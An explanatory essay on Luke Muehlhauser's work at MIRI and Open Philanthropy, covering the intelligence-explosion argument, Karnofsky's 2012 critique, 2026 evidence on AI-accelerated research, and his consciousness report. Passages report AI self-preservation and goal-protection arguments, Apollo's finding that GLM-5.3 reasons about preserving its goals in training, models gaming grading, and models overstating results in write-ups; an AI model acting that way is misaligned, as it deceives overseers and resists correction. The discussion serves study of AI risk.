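# Luke Muehlhauser's work on the intelligence explosion, consciousness and AI governance

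## Who is Luke Muehlhauser, and what did he do at MIRI?

Luke Muehlhauser is a researcher and grantmaker who works on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. From 2011 to 2015 he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He then joined Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaking organisation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. There he wrote a long report on which beings are conscious (2017) and went on to lead grantmaking on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use AI.

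His work at MIRI centered on two ideas, the intelligence explosion and Friendly AI. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems that are good at designing AI build better ones, leading fairly quickly to systems far more capable than humanity. Friendly AI was MIRI's early term for a self-improving AI with stable goals that are good for humans. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm describe the plan as making the AI want what we want before it improves itself beyond our control. They add that what we want is hard to specify.

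Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, its name until 2013. He also wrote the Sequences, the long series of essays at the core of LessWrong, a community blog about human reasoning and its errors. Much of the early public argument about AI risk took place there.

### From an atheism blog to the Singularity Institute

Muehlhauser first found an audience with *Common Sense Atheism*, a blog he started after leaving evangelical Christianity. He explained academic philosophy in plain English and interviewed experts for a podcast. In *My Own Story*, the first chapter of his online book, he recalls finding LessWrong around mid-2010, where he wrote as "lukeprog", and reading a paragraph by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities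 could design still better machines. Muehlhauser thought this followed from things he already believed. He spent a week looking for counterarguments, accepted the idea as likely, and spent the next month reading Yudkowsky.

A week is a short time to search when the claim is that big, and he knew how the story would look to others. He imagines a critic saying that he lost one cosmic mission and went looking for another. He answers in part that a person's motives don't settle whether a claim is true, but he grants that facts about his psychology are some evidence about how far to trust him.

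Muehlhauser quit his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley. He became an intern at MIRI in April 2011, a research fellow in September and executive director in November, though he had never managed anything before. He gave these dates in a comment under Holden Karnofsky's critical 2012 essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

### *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*

Within weeks of becoming director, Muehlhauser was posting chapters of a book for general readers. The third, *Why Spock is Not Rational* (2011), went up on 30 November, and he had posted most of the rest by the spring. MIRI lets readers choose what they pay for the ebook edition, *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (2013), and suggests $2.99. Volunteers translated the book into French, German and other languages.

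Muehlhauser first called the book *Facing the Singularity*. Its original opening, still visible on LessWrong's *Facing the Intelligence Explosion discussion page*, included the warning that "the human era will be over". One reader objected that nothing in the idea of a singularity requires present-day humans to disappear. In the later opening, Muehlhauser dropped the phrase and made the milder but still enormous claim that the intelligence explosion will be the most important event in our history.

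*Facing the Intelligence Explosion* has fifteen short chapters and barely discusses machines until the sixth. The earlier chapters teach what Muehlhauser calls technical rationality, which he defines in *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality* as having a normative and a descriptive part. The normative part is logic, probability theory and decision theory, which provide rules for forming true beliefs and acting to reach your goals. The descriptive part is the psychology of how people actually think, including biases, which are by definition particular ways of breaking the normative rules. Muehlhauser says this outlook is the main reason he takes machine superintelligence seriously.

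He explains the order of the book in *Not Built to Think About AI* (2011). Nobody has met a superhuman AI, so when people try to judge what one would do, they think of films. Psychologists call this habit of judging how likely something is by how easily we can think of a case the availability heuristic. In a 1978 experiment he cites, subjects guessed that accidents kill about as many people as disease, when disease killed sixteen times as many. He adds that people overestimate the chance that several things will all go right and underestimate the chance that at least one of many things will go wrong. He thinks both errors make readers too calm about AI.

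The psychology is standard, but it doesn't show which way people should correct their judgments. Vivid stories of extinction are also easy to call to mind, and the same chapter includes one about an engineered virus. The warning about chains of events that must all come true can also support either side of the argument, as Karnofsky would point out five months later. Treating disagreement as a failure of method also has a social drawback. In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, a published exchange with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, Muehlhauser suspects that they differ over how to reason at all, and compares the gap to the one between scientists and theologians.

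In the book's fourteenth chapter, *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, Muehlhauser describes a race between research that makes AI more capable and research that makes it safe, and thinks capability is pulling ahead. He recommends differential intellectual progress, which means putting progress that reduces risk ahead of progress that increases it, so that the first superhuman AI is a safe one. He asks individuals to give money to groups such as MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and to persuade others to take the problem seriously, above all AI researchers, philanthropists, talented young people and people with influence. On the discussion page, one reader finished the book asking "but now what?", and another called the plan hopeless, given how badly societies have handled the slow and visible harms of energy production.

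### The strategy posts

For people who already accepted the argument, Muehlhauser wrote a different kind of piece. *So You Want to Save the World*, a LessWrong post from 2011, is a long list of open problems in AI safety. He gives a sample of it in *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, where he divides the field into technical problems and strategic ones. The technical examples are these:

- An AI that rewrites its own decision procedure needs grounds for trusting the new version. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, gets in the way. Roughly, a consistent formal system cannot prove that whatever it proves is true, so an agent that acts on proofs has trouble vouching for a successor that reasons as it does.
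- A designer might define an AI's goal in terms of the objects in its model of the world. If the AI later adopts a better model, those objects may have no counterpart in it, and the goal loses its clear meaning.
- Existing methods for learning preferences are too weak to turn what humans want into a goal for a machine. One alternative is to let people reflect on their values for a very long time, perhaps as computer emulations of their brains, but the research needed for that could first give someone a dangerous brain-inspired AI.
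- Philosophers may not settle what is valuable before AI arrives. Someone then has to work out how to act under moral uncertainty, for instance with Nick Bostrom's "parliament", in which rival moral theories bargain with one another.

Most of this assumes a machine with a goal that somebody wrote down. Engineers instead train today's large language models on data and then adjust their behaviour. Learning goals from human preferences has held up best of the four, since developers now routinely train models on people's ratings of their answers.

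The strategic questions have aged better as a group. In 2012 Muehlhauser began a LessWrong series, *AI Risk and Opportunity: A Strategic Analysis*, on how to improve the odds of a good intelligence explosion. One early instalment traces worries about machines back to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863. In another, posted on 1 April, Muehlhauser listed the questions he wanted answered (Muehlhauser, 2012). He asked how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race, how the field could attract more money, and what would keep a team building Friendly AI altruistic once it was close to succeeding. He also wanted economic models of brain emulations and self-improving systems, and better ways to foresee and steer technology.

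The post doesn't rank these questions and ends with a request for readers to say which were most important and easiest to make progress on. That is thin as strategy, and the firm recommendations from this period are still those in the book, which put safety research first, then money and persuasion. But governments and companies now argue over the question about arms races, and Muehlhauser later spent a decade at an organisation that could pay people to work on it.

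### Karnofsky's criticism

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few to donors. He had looked at the Institute before Muehlhauser arrived. GiveWell (2010) said on its blog that the risks and upsides of AI were enormous, but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. On 11 May 2012, Karnofsky explained his reasons at length on LessWrong, including three objections to the Institute's argument.

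Karnofsky thought a "Friendly" superintelligence would be extremely dangerous. If the Institute built one, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, even with a safety argument that the Institute believed was airtight and that a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

Karnofsky also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. In his terms, an agent computes which action would most increase some quantity and then takes it, while a tool does the same computation and reports the result. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides what to do with it. Nearly all software can run as a tool, so he expected advanced AI to work that way by default, and he expected such a tool to help people design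 safe agents. He named the 2012 chapter that Muehlhauser wrote with Anna Salamon as one of the places where the Institute simply assumed that advanced AI would be an agent.

Finally, he found the Institute's scenario far more specific than it looked. Many things had to go right for today's theory of Friendliness to matter later, and he thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would be irrelevant or close to it.

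Karnofsky's complaints about the organisation were blunter. He said it had few impressive endorsements and no clear measures of success. Its staff seemed to think they were more rational than other people, with little to show for it, and they spent their time on blogging and rationality training though the stated aim was a theory of safe AI. Someone had also stolen $118,803 from it, about 22% of a year's budget. (Karnofsky dates the theft to 2009; Muehlhauser, in a comment, dates it to 2010.) Karnofsky advised donors to hold their money back, which he thought would serve the Institute's own mission.

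### The reply, and what changed

Muehlhauser read a draft of Karnofsky's essay before publication and told him that its complaints were either correct, especially those about the Institute's past competence, or wrong for reasons the Institute had never clearly explained. He published his full answer, *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012), in July, responding to the essay point by point.

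Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI is very hard and added some difficulties that Karnofsky had left out. On tools, he relied largely on a companion post in which Yudkowsky argued that a powerful tool has hidden dangers of its own, and that finding them takes the same experts whichever design you choose. Muehlhauser added that agents are more useful than tools, so even if six careful teams build only tools, a seventh may build an agent. Karnofsky had already argued that a programmer reckless enough to release an agent for the sake of power would not stop to apply a theory of Friendliness either, so the remedy would be security against such people. Both men were partly right about what followed. Chatbots reached the public as something close to Karnofsky's tools, with no written-down goal to maximise, and developers then turned the same models into agents because agents are worth more.

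Muehlhauser answered the charge that the scenario was too specific by arguing that the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on a sudden intelligence explosion. He expected machines to eventually do most tasks, because they are easy to copy and modify, but not necessarily to do things we like. He thought research and coordination could improve the odds of a good outcome, and that it made sense to start early because the work may take a long time and the change may come fast. An intelligence explosion could make it fast, and so could what he called a computing overhang, in which hardware is already plentiful when somebody finds the right software. One AI could then become ten billion as quickly as files can be copied.

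This is the most durable part of the reply, though it supports concern about AI in general more than it supports the Institute's own research. Muehlhauser tried to address this by redefining the research team as people whose expertise includes judging which work will stay relevant. One commenter found this "unsettling" and saw it as a way to avoid saying anything specific. Muehlhauser replied that it would be worse to pretend, so early on, to know enough to commit to a single approach.

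Another commenter asked why governments could not just ban dangerous research. Muehlhauser thought a ban would be unenforceable because AI research needs "a few computers", whereas nuclear weapons need rare material that inspectors can track. He also thought no monitor could recognise dangerous code before anyone had written it. Frontier models, however, need huge clusters of specialised chips, and his later governance proposals depend on those chips being trackable.

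He conceded nearly every criticism of how the Institute had been run, including that its arguments were often vague, that it had hardly tried to get endorsements, and that its leaders had often been "pretty irrational" about building an organisation. He defended the blogging and conferences, arguing that a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a supply of gifted mathematicians, and that the Institute had to build a movement to get either.

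Most of the changes he listed under Karnofsky's essay were ordinary administrative improvements. Before September 2011 the Institute had no working donor database, no strategic plan and almost no record of what its projects cost, and it ignored its accountant's advice. By May 2012 it had the database and the plan, monthly progress reports, a list of its research problems, shared work logs, and consolidated bank accounts that three or four people checked regularly. He was also getting more papers out, with remote collaborators working most of the hours. He wrote that the Institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function". All of this is his own account, and it is better evidence about the Institute's administration than about its research.

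Yudkowsky argued that the Institute could not have made any of these fixes without more funding. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, writing that most of them were cheap and came from a beginner's guide to running nonprofits. He added that when he called the Institute's advisers, most of them told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He also admitted that as an intern he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate. Yudkowsky then explained, in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, that he had known he couldn't run the organisation himself, that the people he had hoped would run it hadn't managed to either, and that the money had kept it running long enough to hire Muehlhauser.

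Karnofsky thanked both men and held to his view that the broader an organisation's mission, the more impressive its team has to be. The three were still talking the next year. According to Open Philanthropy's record of a *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky would next write up open problems in Friendly AI, while Muehlhauser and two colleagues handled administration and research workshops. Muehlhauser was also running small trials to see what worked in outreach, strategy research and technical research.

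### After MIRI

In 2015 Muehlhauser went to work for Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell Labs, the project for which Karnofsky had critically reviewed the Institute. According to Coefficient Giving's official biography, *Luke Muehlhauser*, he began as a research analyst and covered social science, global catastrophic risks, animal consciousness and forecasting before he took over the AI governance grants.

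He also sat on the board of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had commented on a draft of Karnofsky's essay in 2012. Muehlhauser left the board in May 2024, and Anthropic said he wanted to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy.

His job narrowed in July 2026, when Coefficient Giving put Caleb Watney in charge of its US AI policy work (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a science and technology policy think tank, and Muehlhauser had helped recruit him for the role. Muehlhauser renamed his own team AI Governance & International Policy. It may still make some US grants, but Coefficient Giving hopes Watney will eventually take over all of them.

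## What was his case for an intelligence explosion, and how has it fared?

Muehlhauser made his fullest case in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a chapter he wrote in 2012 with Anna Salamon, a colleague at MIRI, for the academic anthology *Singularity Hypotheses*. They argue that people have a substantial chance of building human-level AI before 2100, and that vastly superhuman AI would then probably follow through an intelligence explosion. They warn that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value, but think a controlled one would do enormous good.

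Muehlhauser and Salamon count a system as human-level AI if it matches or exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest. They define intelligence as optimization power divided by resources used, where optimization power is an agent's ability to achieve its goals across many kinds of environment. A chess program that plays better only because it has ten times as many processors has gained optimization power but not intelligence. This definition leaves out most of what people associate with the word "intelligence". In a companion chapter, Muehlhauser and Helm prefer the term "superoptimizer", because being good at reaching goals doesn't make a machine honest or modest.

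### Human-level AI before 2100

Muehlhauser and Salamon distrust the usual ways of forecasting AI because experts have a poor record and hardware trends don't show when somebody will find the right software. One of their methods is much cruder. It treats each year since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, as the toss of a weighted coin that lands heads if someone builds human-level AI that year.

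If the yearly chance of AI were 10%, the probability of 56 years in a row without it would be 0.9^56, or about 0.3%, so by 2012 the yearly chance was very unlikely to be that high. To estimate an unknown chance from a run of failures, the chapter cites Laplace's rule of succession. The rule starts by treating every possible value of the yearly chance as equally likely, then updates on the record. After n failures and no successes, the probability that the next m tries also fail is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). With 56 failures so far and 88 years from 2013 to 2100, that is 57/145, or 39%. The rule therefore gives a chance of AI by 2100 of 1 − 57/145, or about 61%. The arithmetic in this paragraph is ours.

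Muehlhauser and Salamon treat this only as a starting point, because the coin leaves out everything we know about AI except that nobody has built it yet. Researchers in 2012 had far more computing power, data and colleagues than researchers in 1956, so the years are not equivalent. The answer also depends on the starting date, and counting from Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation lowers it to about 53%. Muehlhauser and Salamon then discuss what could bring AI sooner, such as better algorithms, huge data sets and the money to be made, and what could delay it, such as the end of Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip), a shortage of easy discoveries, or the collapse of society. They conclude with a wide range of dates.

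In *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), Muehlhauser argued that nobody should be even 70% confident either that AI was less than 30 years away or that it was more than 100 years away. At Open Philanthropy, he examined the common claim that AI experts always promise too much. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), he concluded that the real hype about human-level AI ran from about 1956 to 1973, and that people often exaggerate even that. The boom of the 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs. If he is right, there are fewer failed predictions of human-level AI than the common claim suggests, and they are weaker evidence against new predictions.

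By late 2026, forecasters were debating much nearer dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave the views of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By their definition, a company has reached this point when it would rather keep its AIs and fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a standard at least as demanding as Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition of human-level AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. They published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, and their separate methods give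 dates from early 2027 to mid-2028.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In a conversation published in November, his median date for full automation was 2040 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). The host, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, had just shortened his own forecast. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but he now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

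Even Erdil's date is sixty years before the chapter's deadline. So the claim about timing has held up very well, partly because it was modest and committed Muehlhauser and Salamon to very little about this decade.

### Why superhuman AI might follow

Muehlhauser and Salamon see no reason to think that humans are near the ceiling of possible intelligence. They list seven advantages that a machine could have over a human brain:

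- **Computing resources.** A brain has to fit inside a skull and has roughly 85 to 100 billion neurons. A machine could fill a warehouse.
- **Communication speed.** Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or less, and software can move to faster hardware.
- **Serial depth.** Neurons fire slowly, so a brain can't quickly do anything that takes more than about a hundred steps in sequence.
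- **Duplicability.** Anyone with spare hardware can copy a finished AI, whereas a human expert takes decades to raise and train.
- **Editability.** Programmers, or the AI itself, can change its code and test the result.
- **Goal coordination.** Copies can share exactly the same goals and avoid the quarrels that slow human groups down.
- **Rationality.** Designers could build a machine to follow the rules of probability and decision theory more closely than people do.

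A human-level AI can design AI, so these advantages would also help it build its successor. Any work that people still have to do could hold up the rest, an objection Muehlhauser and Salamon address in a footnote about bottlenecks. We can illustrate this with our own arithmetic. If automated tasks take no time at all, the speed-up is 1/(1 − share automated). Going from 50% to 51% automated raises the speed-up only from 2 to 2.04, while going from 98% to 99% doubles it from 50 to 100. On this picture, automation can have modest effects for years and then an enormous effect as the last few tasks are automated.

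In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, uses the same calculation to reach a more pessimistic conclusion about growth. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. The two arguments are compatible, but they differ on whether some part of the work will stay slow. Thorstad's candidates include mining materials, building factories and generating energy.

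He is mainly answering the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, who defended the idea in 2010 and 2014 respectively, but his other objections apply to Muehlhauser and Salamon too. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and asks why their intelligence should then keep growing so fast. Even if it doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years.

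Thorstad's main worry is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. The chip industry kept Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014, but its research productivity fell eighteen-fold, and only huge increases in staff and money made up the difference. The seven machine advantages don't answer this worry, because they concern the researcher's abilities rather than how many good ideas are left to find. He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

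Riley Harris summarised the paper for the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers debated it in the comments. One cited work by Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu showing that growth can accelerate without limit even when ideas get much harder to find. This can happen if AI does most of the work and the extra output pays for more AI workers, so that the number of researchers rises faster than each one's productivity falls. A defender of the paper answered that Thorstad treats diminishing returns as a reason for doubt, not as decisive, and asks believers for arguments strong enough to overcome that doubt. Another reader asked in 2024 what evidence, short of an actual explosion, would persuade him. Some evidence of that kind now exists.

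### Is the feedback loop running?

The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Over 11 weeks, its researchers read internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. They tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

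These numbers are uncertain. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and dropped to 1.4 when the team included models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that the team has so far found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further. This counts against the idea that good ideas for improving AI have nearly run out. But Thorstad's objection concerns growth over many rounds of improvement and several orders of magnitude, which one company's good year can't settle.

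The companies' own figures show AI's role in their research growing rapidly. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents finished, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

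Putting Anthropic's 26% into the bottleneck formula gives a speed-up of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as implying that AI has made progress 1.7 times faster, which would require 41%. The comparison is again ours, and it is rough because supervised work takes time and research also has to wait for computers. Both percentages are on the flat part of the curve, where one more percentage point of automation adds little speed. Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument depends on the steep part, which AI has not yet reached.

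It may also be harder to reach than the averages suggest. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave models a more creative task, asking them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but didn't fully solve the task. If inventing new methods stays slow, automating the rest of AI research will speed it up a lot without causing an intelligence explosion.

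Erdil's doubts are of this kind. Some people expect a fixed stock of computers to be enough for an intelligence explosion, because better AIs would use it so much more efficiently that each advance would help produce the next, for many orders of magnitude. Patel reports that Erdil puts the chance of this happening within three years at 10–20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. They agreed that either number is high enough to justify having a plan.

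Robin Hanson, an economist and long-standing critic of MIRI's views, had a different objection. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, called him one of the best-informed critics of a "local" explosion, in which one small team finds a brilliant design and its AI outgrows the rest of the world within days or months. Hanson thought this sounded like the plot of a comic book and gave fifteen reasons against it, including that the overall design of AI systems had mattered only modestly in sixty years of research and that hardware seemed to drive progress in algorithms. Muehlhauser replied "Definitely agree!" to a reader who complained that the sources behind such claims were often weaker than Hanson made them sound.

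Hanson has been more right than wrong about this so far. The speed-up is appearing at several rich companies with enormous computing clusters, and no small project has produced it with a clever idea alone. But Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument doesn't require the speed-up to come from a small project. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) goes further in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubting that the safety debate should revolve around an explosion at all. Muehlhauser made much the same point to Karnofsky in 2012, arguing that the case for worry didn't depend on a sudden explosion.

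### Why it could destroy what we value

The argument for danger starts from four convergent instrumental goals, aims that help with almost any final goal. Muehlhauser and Salamon take them from Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. An advanced AI would tend to preserve itself, because it can't pursue its goals if it no longer exists. It would protect the content of its goals, because a future version with different goals would stop working toward the present ones. It would also improve its own reasoning and acquire resources. A machine that outdid us at science, manufacturing and strategy would have no reason to bargain with us, and could destroy what we care about without any ill will, as a side effect of using the same resources for something else.

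In his published reply in the same anthology, Hanson argued that none of this was special to AI. He said that power has grown throughout history, growth has sped up, and values have changed faster as a result, so people now live alongside younger, more powerful generations whose values they may dislike. He quoted the chapter's warning about superior machines, replacing the word "AI" with "descendants". Parents, he noted, have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. In his view, Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted certainty, and wanted the world to hold back more capable descendants until they had it. He called people who want this "value totalitarians". Their plan would need either every team to agree on good values or the first successful team to stop all the others. He was wary of giving anyone that much power, but still thought the option deserved consideration.

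Someone later copied the reply into a forum post, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, and answered it on the authors' behalf. The poster wrote that calling a computer virus your descendant is no reason to treat it like a child. The poster also argued that a designer can't avoid choosing a machine's values, and that if giving it friendly values is brainwashing, then so is building it in a way that gives it unfriendly ones. A commenter added that human generations rarely have both the power and the inclination to exterminate their elders, so the real disagreement is over how different the machines' values will be.

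That seems right, and it makes much of Hanson's objection a factual question. His point about power is harder to answer, because a remedy that depends on the first team stopping everyone else is dangerous even if that team is trustworthy. In November 2026, Erdil and Kokotajlo were still debating whether superintelligence would be more like descendants or invaders, and how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice.

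There is now a little direct evidence about goal preservation. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), the safety lab Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally reasons unprompted about how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, and Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. This is recognisably the behaviour Muehlhauser and Salamon predicted, though in a kind of system they hadn't imagined. But it happens only occasionally, and language models learn from text that includes this argument, so GLM-5.3 may be partly repeating what people have written about AI. The finding falls far short of showing that almost any advanced AI will protect its goals.

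### The machines that arrived, and the advice

Muehlhauser and Salamon gave a lot of attention to whole brain emulation (copying a particular human brain in software), which has played no part in the advances since. For AI built from scratch, they wanted a transparent design with a clearly defined utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome. They worried that opaque systems might have no clear "slot" for good goals.

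The opaque systems have become dominant. Muehlhauser and Helm had set aside the reinforcement learning agents of their day, which learn by maximising a reward. They thought such an agent might seize control of its own reward signal, and might never become superintelligent because it had no model of itself to protect or improve. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train the most capable models. The worry about reward has held up better, since models do find ways to exploit flaws in how they are graded. Muehlhauser and Salamon also deserve credit for listing massive data sets among the things that could speed up AI, well before anyone had trained a chatbot on much of the internet.

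They mainly recommended differential intellectual progress, which Muehlhauser's book also recommends, because there might be no second chance. One difficulty is telling safety work from capability work. Paul Christiano invented reinforcement learning from human feedback while leading OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. The method made models better at following instructions and also helped turn them into hugely popular products.

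MIRI itself no longer relies on safety research outpacing AI development. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) keep the old premises that AI won't stop at the human level and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, but they look to an aggressive policy response to prevent catastrophe. Christiano isn't confident in the research either. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview that Patel (2026) published in November, he said that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AIs will work out the answer during the intelligence explosion, the reverse of the order Muehlhauser and Salamon recommended.

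## Which beings did he conclude might be conscious?

At Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser spent more than 800 hours studying which beings are what philosophers call moral patients, meaning that they matter morally for their own sake. Open Philanthropy funds work to improve the lives of farm animals, and it chooses causes partly by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, so it first had to decide whether animals such as chickens and fish count. Muehlhauser's *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* is about 140,000 words long. He warns that he is not a specialist and that the report is long because it covers many fields shallowly.

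He examined one criterion, phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. Philosophers have proposed others, such as self-awareness, rational agency or simply being human. Muehlhauser began with consciousness because he thought it was the most widely accepted criterion and was most confident in it himself. Several of the others also presuppose it, since a creature must be conscious to feel pleasure or pain. He said little about pleasure and pain, though he suspected that he might not care about a creature whose experiences were never pleasant or unpleasant. So even a high probability that an animal is conscious would not show that it can suffer.

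### Definition and assumptions

Muehlhauser defines consciousness by example, following the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Sights, vivid emotions and dreams are conscious, while the release of growth hormone and knowledge you aren't using at the moment are not. Consciousness is the most obvious thing that the first group has and the second lacks. Muehlhauser adds that when he twisted an ankle playing basketball as a teenager, he would notice only seconds later, once play had stopped. The rush of pain he felt then was conscious, but whatever his nervous system did with the injury before that apparently wasn't.

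His assumptions include physicalism, the view that physical processes fully explain consciousness, and functionalism, the view that anything doing the right kind of information processing is conscious, whatever it is made of. He also assumes that the boundary between conscious and unconscious is fuzzy, like the boundary between living and nonliving things.

The fourth assumption, illusionism, is the view that experience seems to have properties it lacks. For example, each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it, yet the visual field seems to have no gap. Scientists only have to explain why vision seems continuous. Muehlhauser thinks they likewise only have to explain why experiences seem to have an inner quality that no account of brain mechanisms could capture. He doesn't deny that people are conscious.

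He held all four views before he started. He came away more convinced, and admits that this could be confirmation bias. But he doubts that physicalism and functionalism affect his conclusions about animals very much, and he isn't sure that illusionism does.

### Theories and clues

Muehlhauser found no theory of consciousness good enough to use for judging which animals are conscious. According to the philosopher Michael Tye, a mental state is conscious if it represents general features of things, in finer detail than we have concepts for, and is ready to affect beliefs and desires. Muehlhauser asks what counts as a belief in this theory, and suspects it would imply that some webcams are conscious. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once. He asks why sharing information this way would make someone insist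 that they have experiences.

Muehlhauser tests a theory of consciousness by asking whether engineers could use it to build a robot that reports being conscious because it is conscious. He thinks the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's theory comes a little closer to passing this test than most, because it tries to explain why people believe that experience is more than brain activity.

Without a theory of consciousness, Muehlhauser listed about forty features that might indicate it, from guarding a wound to recognising oneself in a mirror. He began a table of which animals have them but left most of it blank. More seriously, many of these features also seem to occur without consciousness. He quotes the neurologist Antonio Damasio's account of a patient who, during an epileptic seizure, picked up a cup of coffee and drank from it with no sign of awareness. Slime moulds can solve mazes even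 though they have no neurons.

Muehlhauser finds it plausible that any intelligent behaviour could, in principle, come from a system with no conscious experience. He imagines an impossibly large table that lists the right response to every input a human brain could receive. A system using this table would talk about consciousness just as we do, but he is confident that it wouldn't be conscious. The example shows at most that behaviour alone can't settle whether something is conscious. He still thinks it reasonable to presume that mammals are conscious, because their brains resemble ours.

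### Does consciousness require a cortex?

If consciousness required a particular part of the brain, Muehlhauser could rule out animals that lack that part. The usual candidate is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, or more narrowly the neocortex, which chickens and trout don't have. Supporters of this view point out that we seem to be aware of some activity in the cortex and of none elsewhere, and that consciousness disappears when certain cortical operations break down.

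Muehlhauser checked this against vision, the area he thought neuroscientists understood best. Melvyn Goodale and David Milner argue that the human brain processes sight in two largely separate streams. The ventral stream identifies objects and usually leads to conscious experience, while the dorsal stream guides movement and doesn't lead to conscious experience. They compare this to using a robot on Mars, where a human operator picks out an interesting rock and the robot works out how to grasp it.

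Their best-known patient, Dee Fletcher, survived carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988. Afterwards she could see colours and the tiny hairs on a hand, but not shapes. She guessed that a metal and plastic flashlight was a kitchen utensil, then recognised it as soon as she held it. When she had to say whether two rectangles of equal area had the same shape, she did no better than chance with the three closest to a square. Yet she could turn her hand to the correct angle to post a card through a tilted slot, although she couldn't report the angle.

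Experiments on frogs support the same conclusion. David Ingle rewired part of the frogs' visual system. The frogs then snapped at prey in the wrong direction but still jumped around barriers normally, so a single picture of the world cannot have guided both actions.

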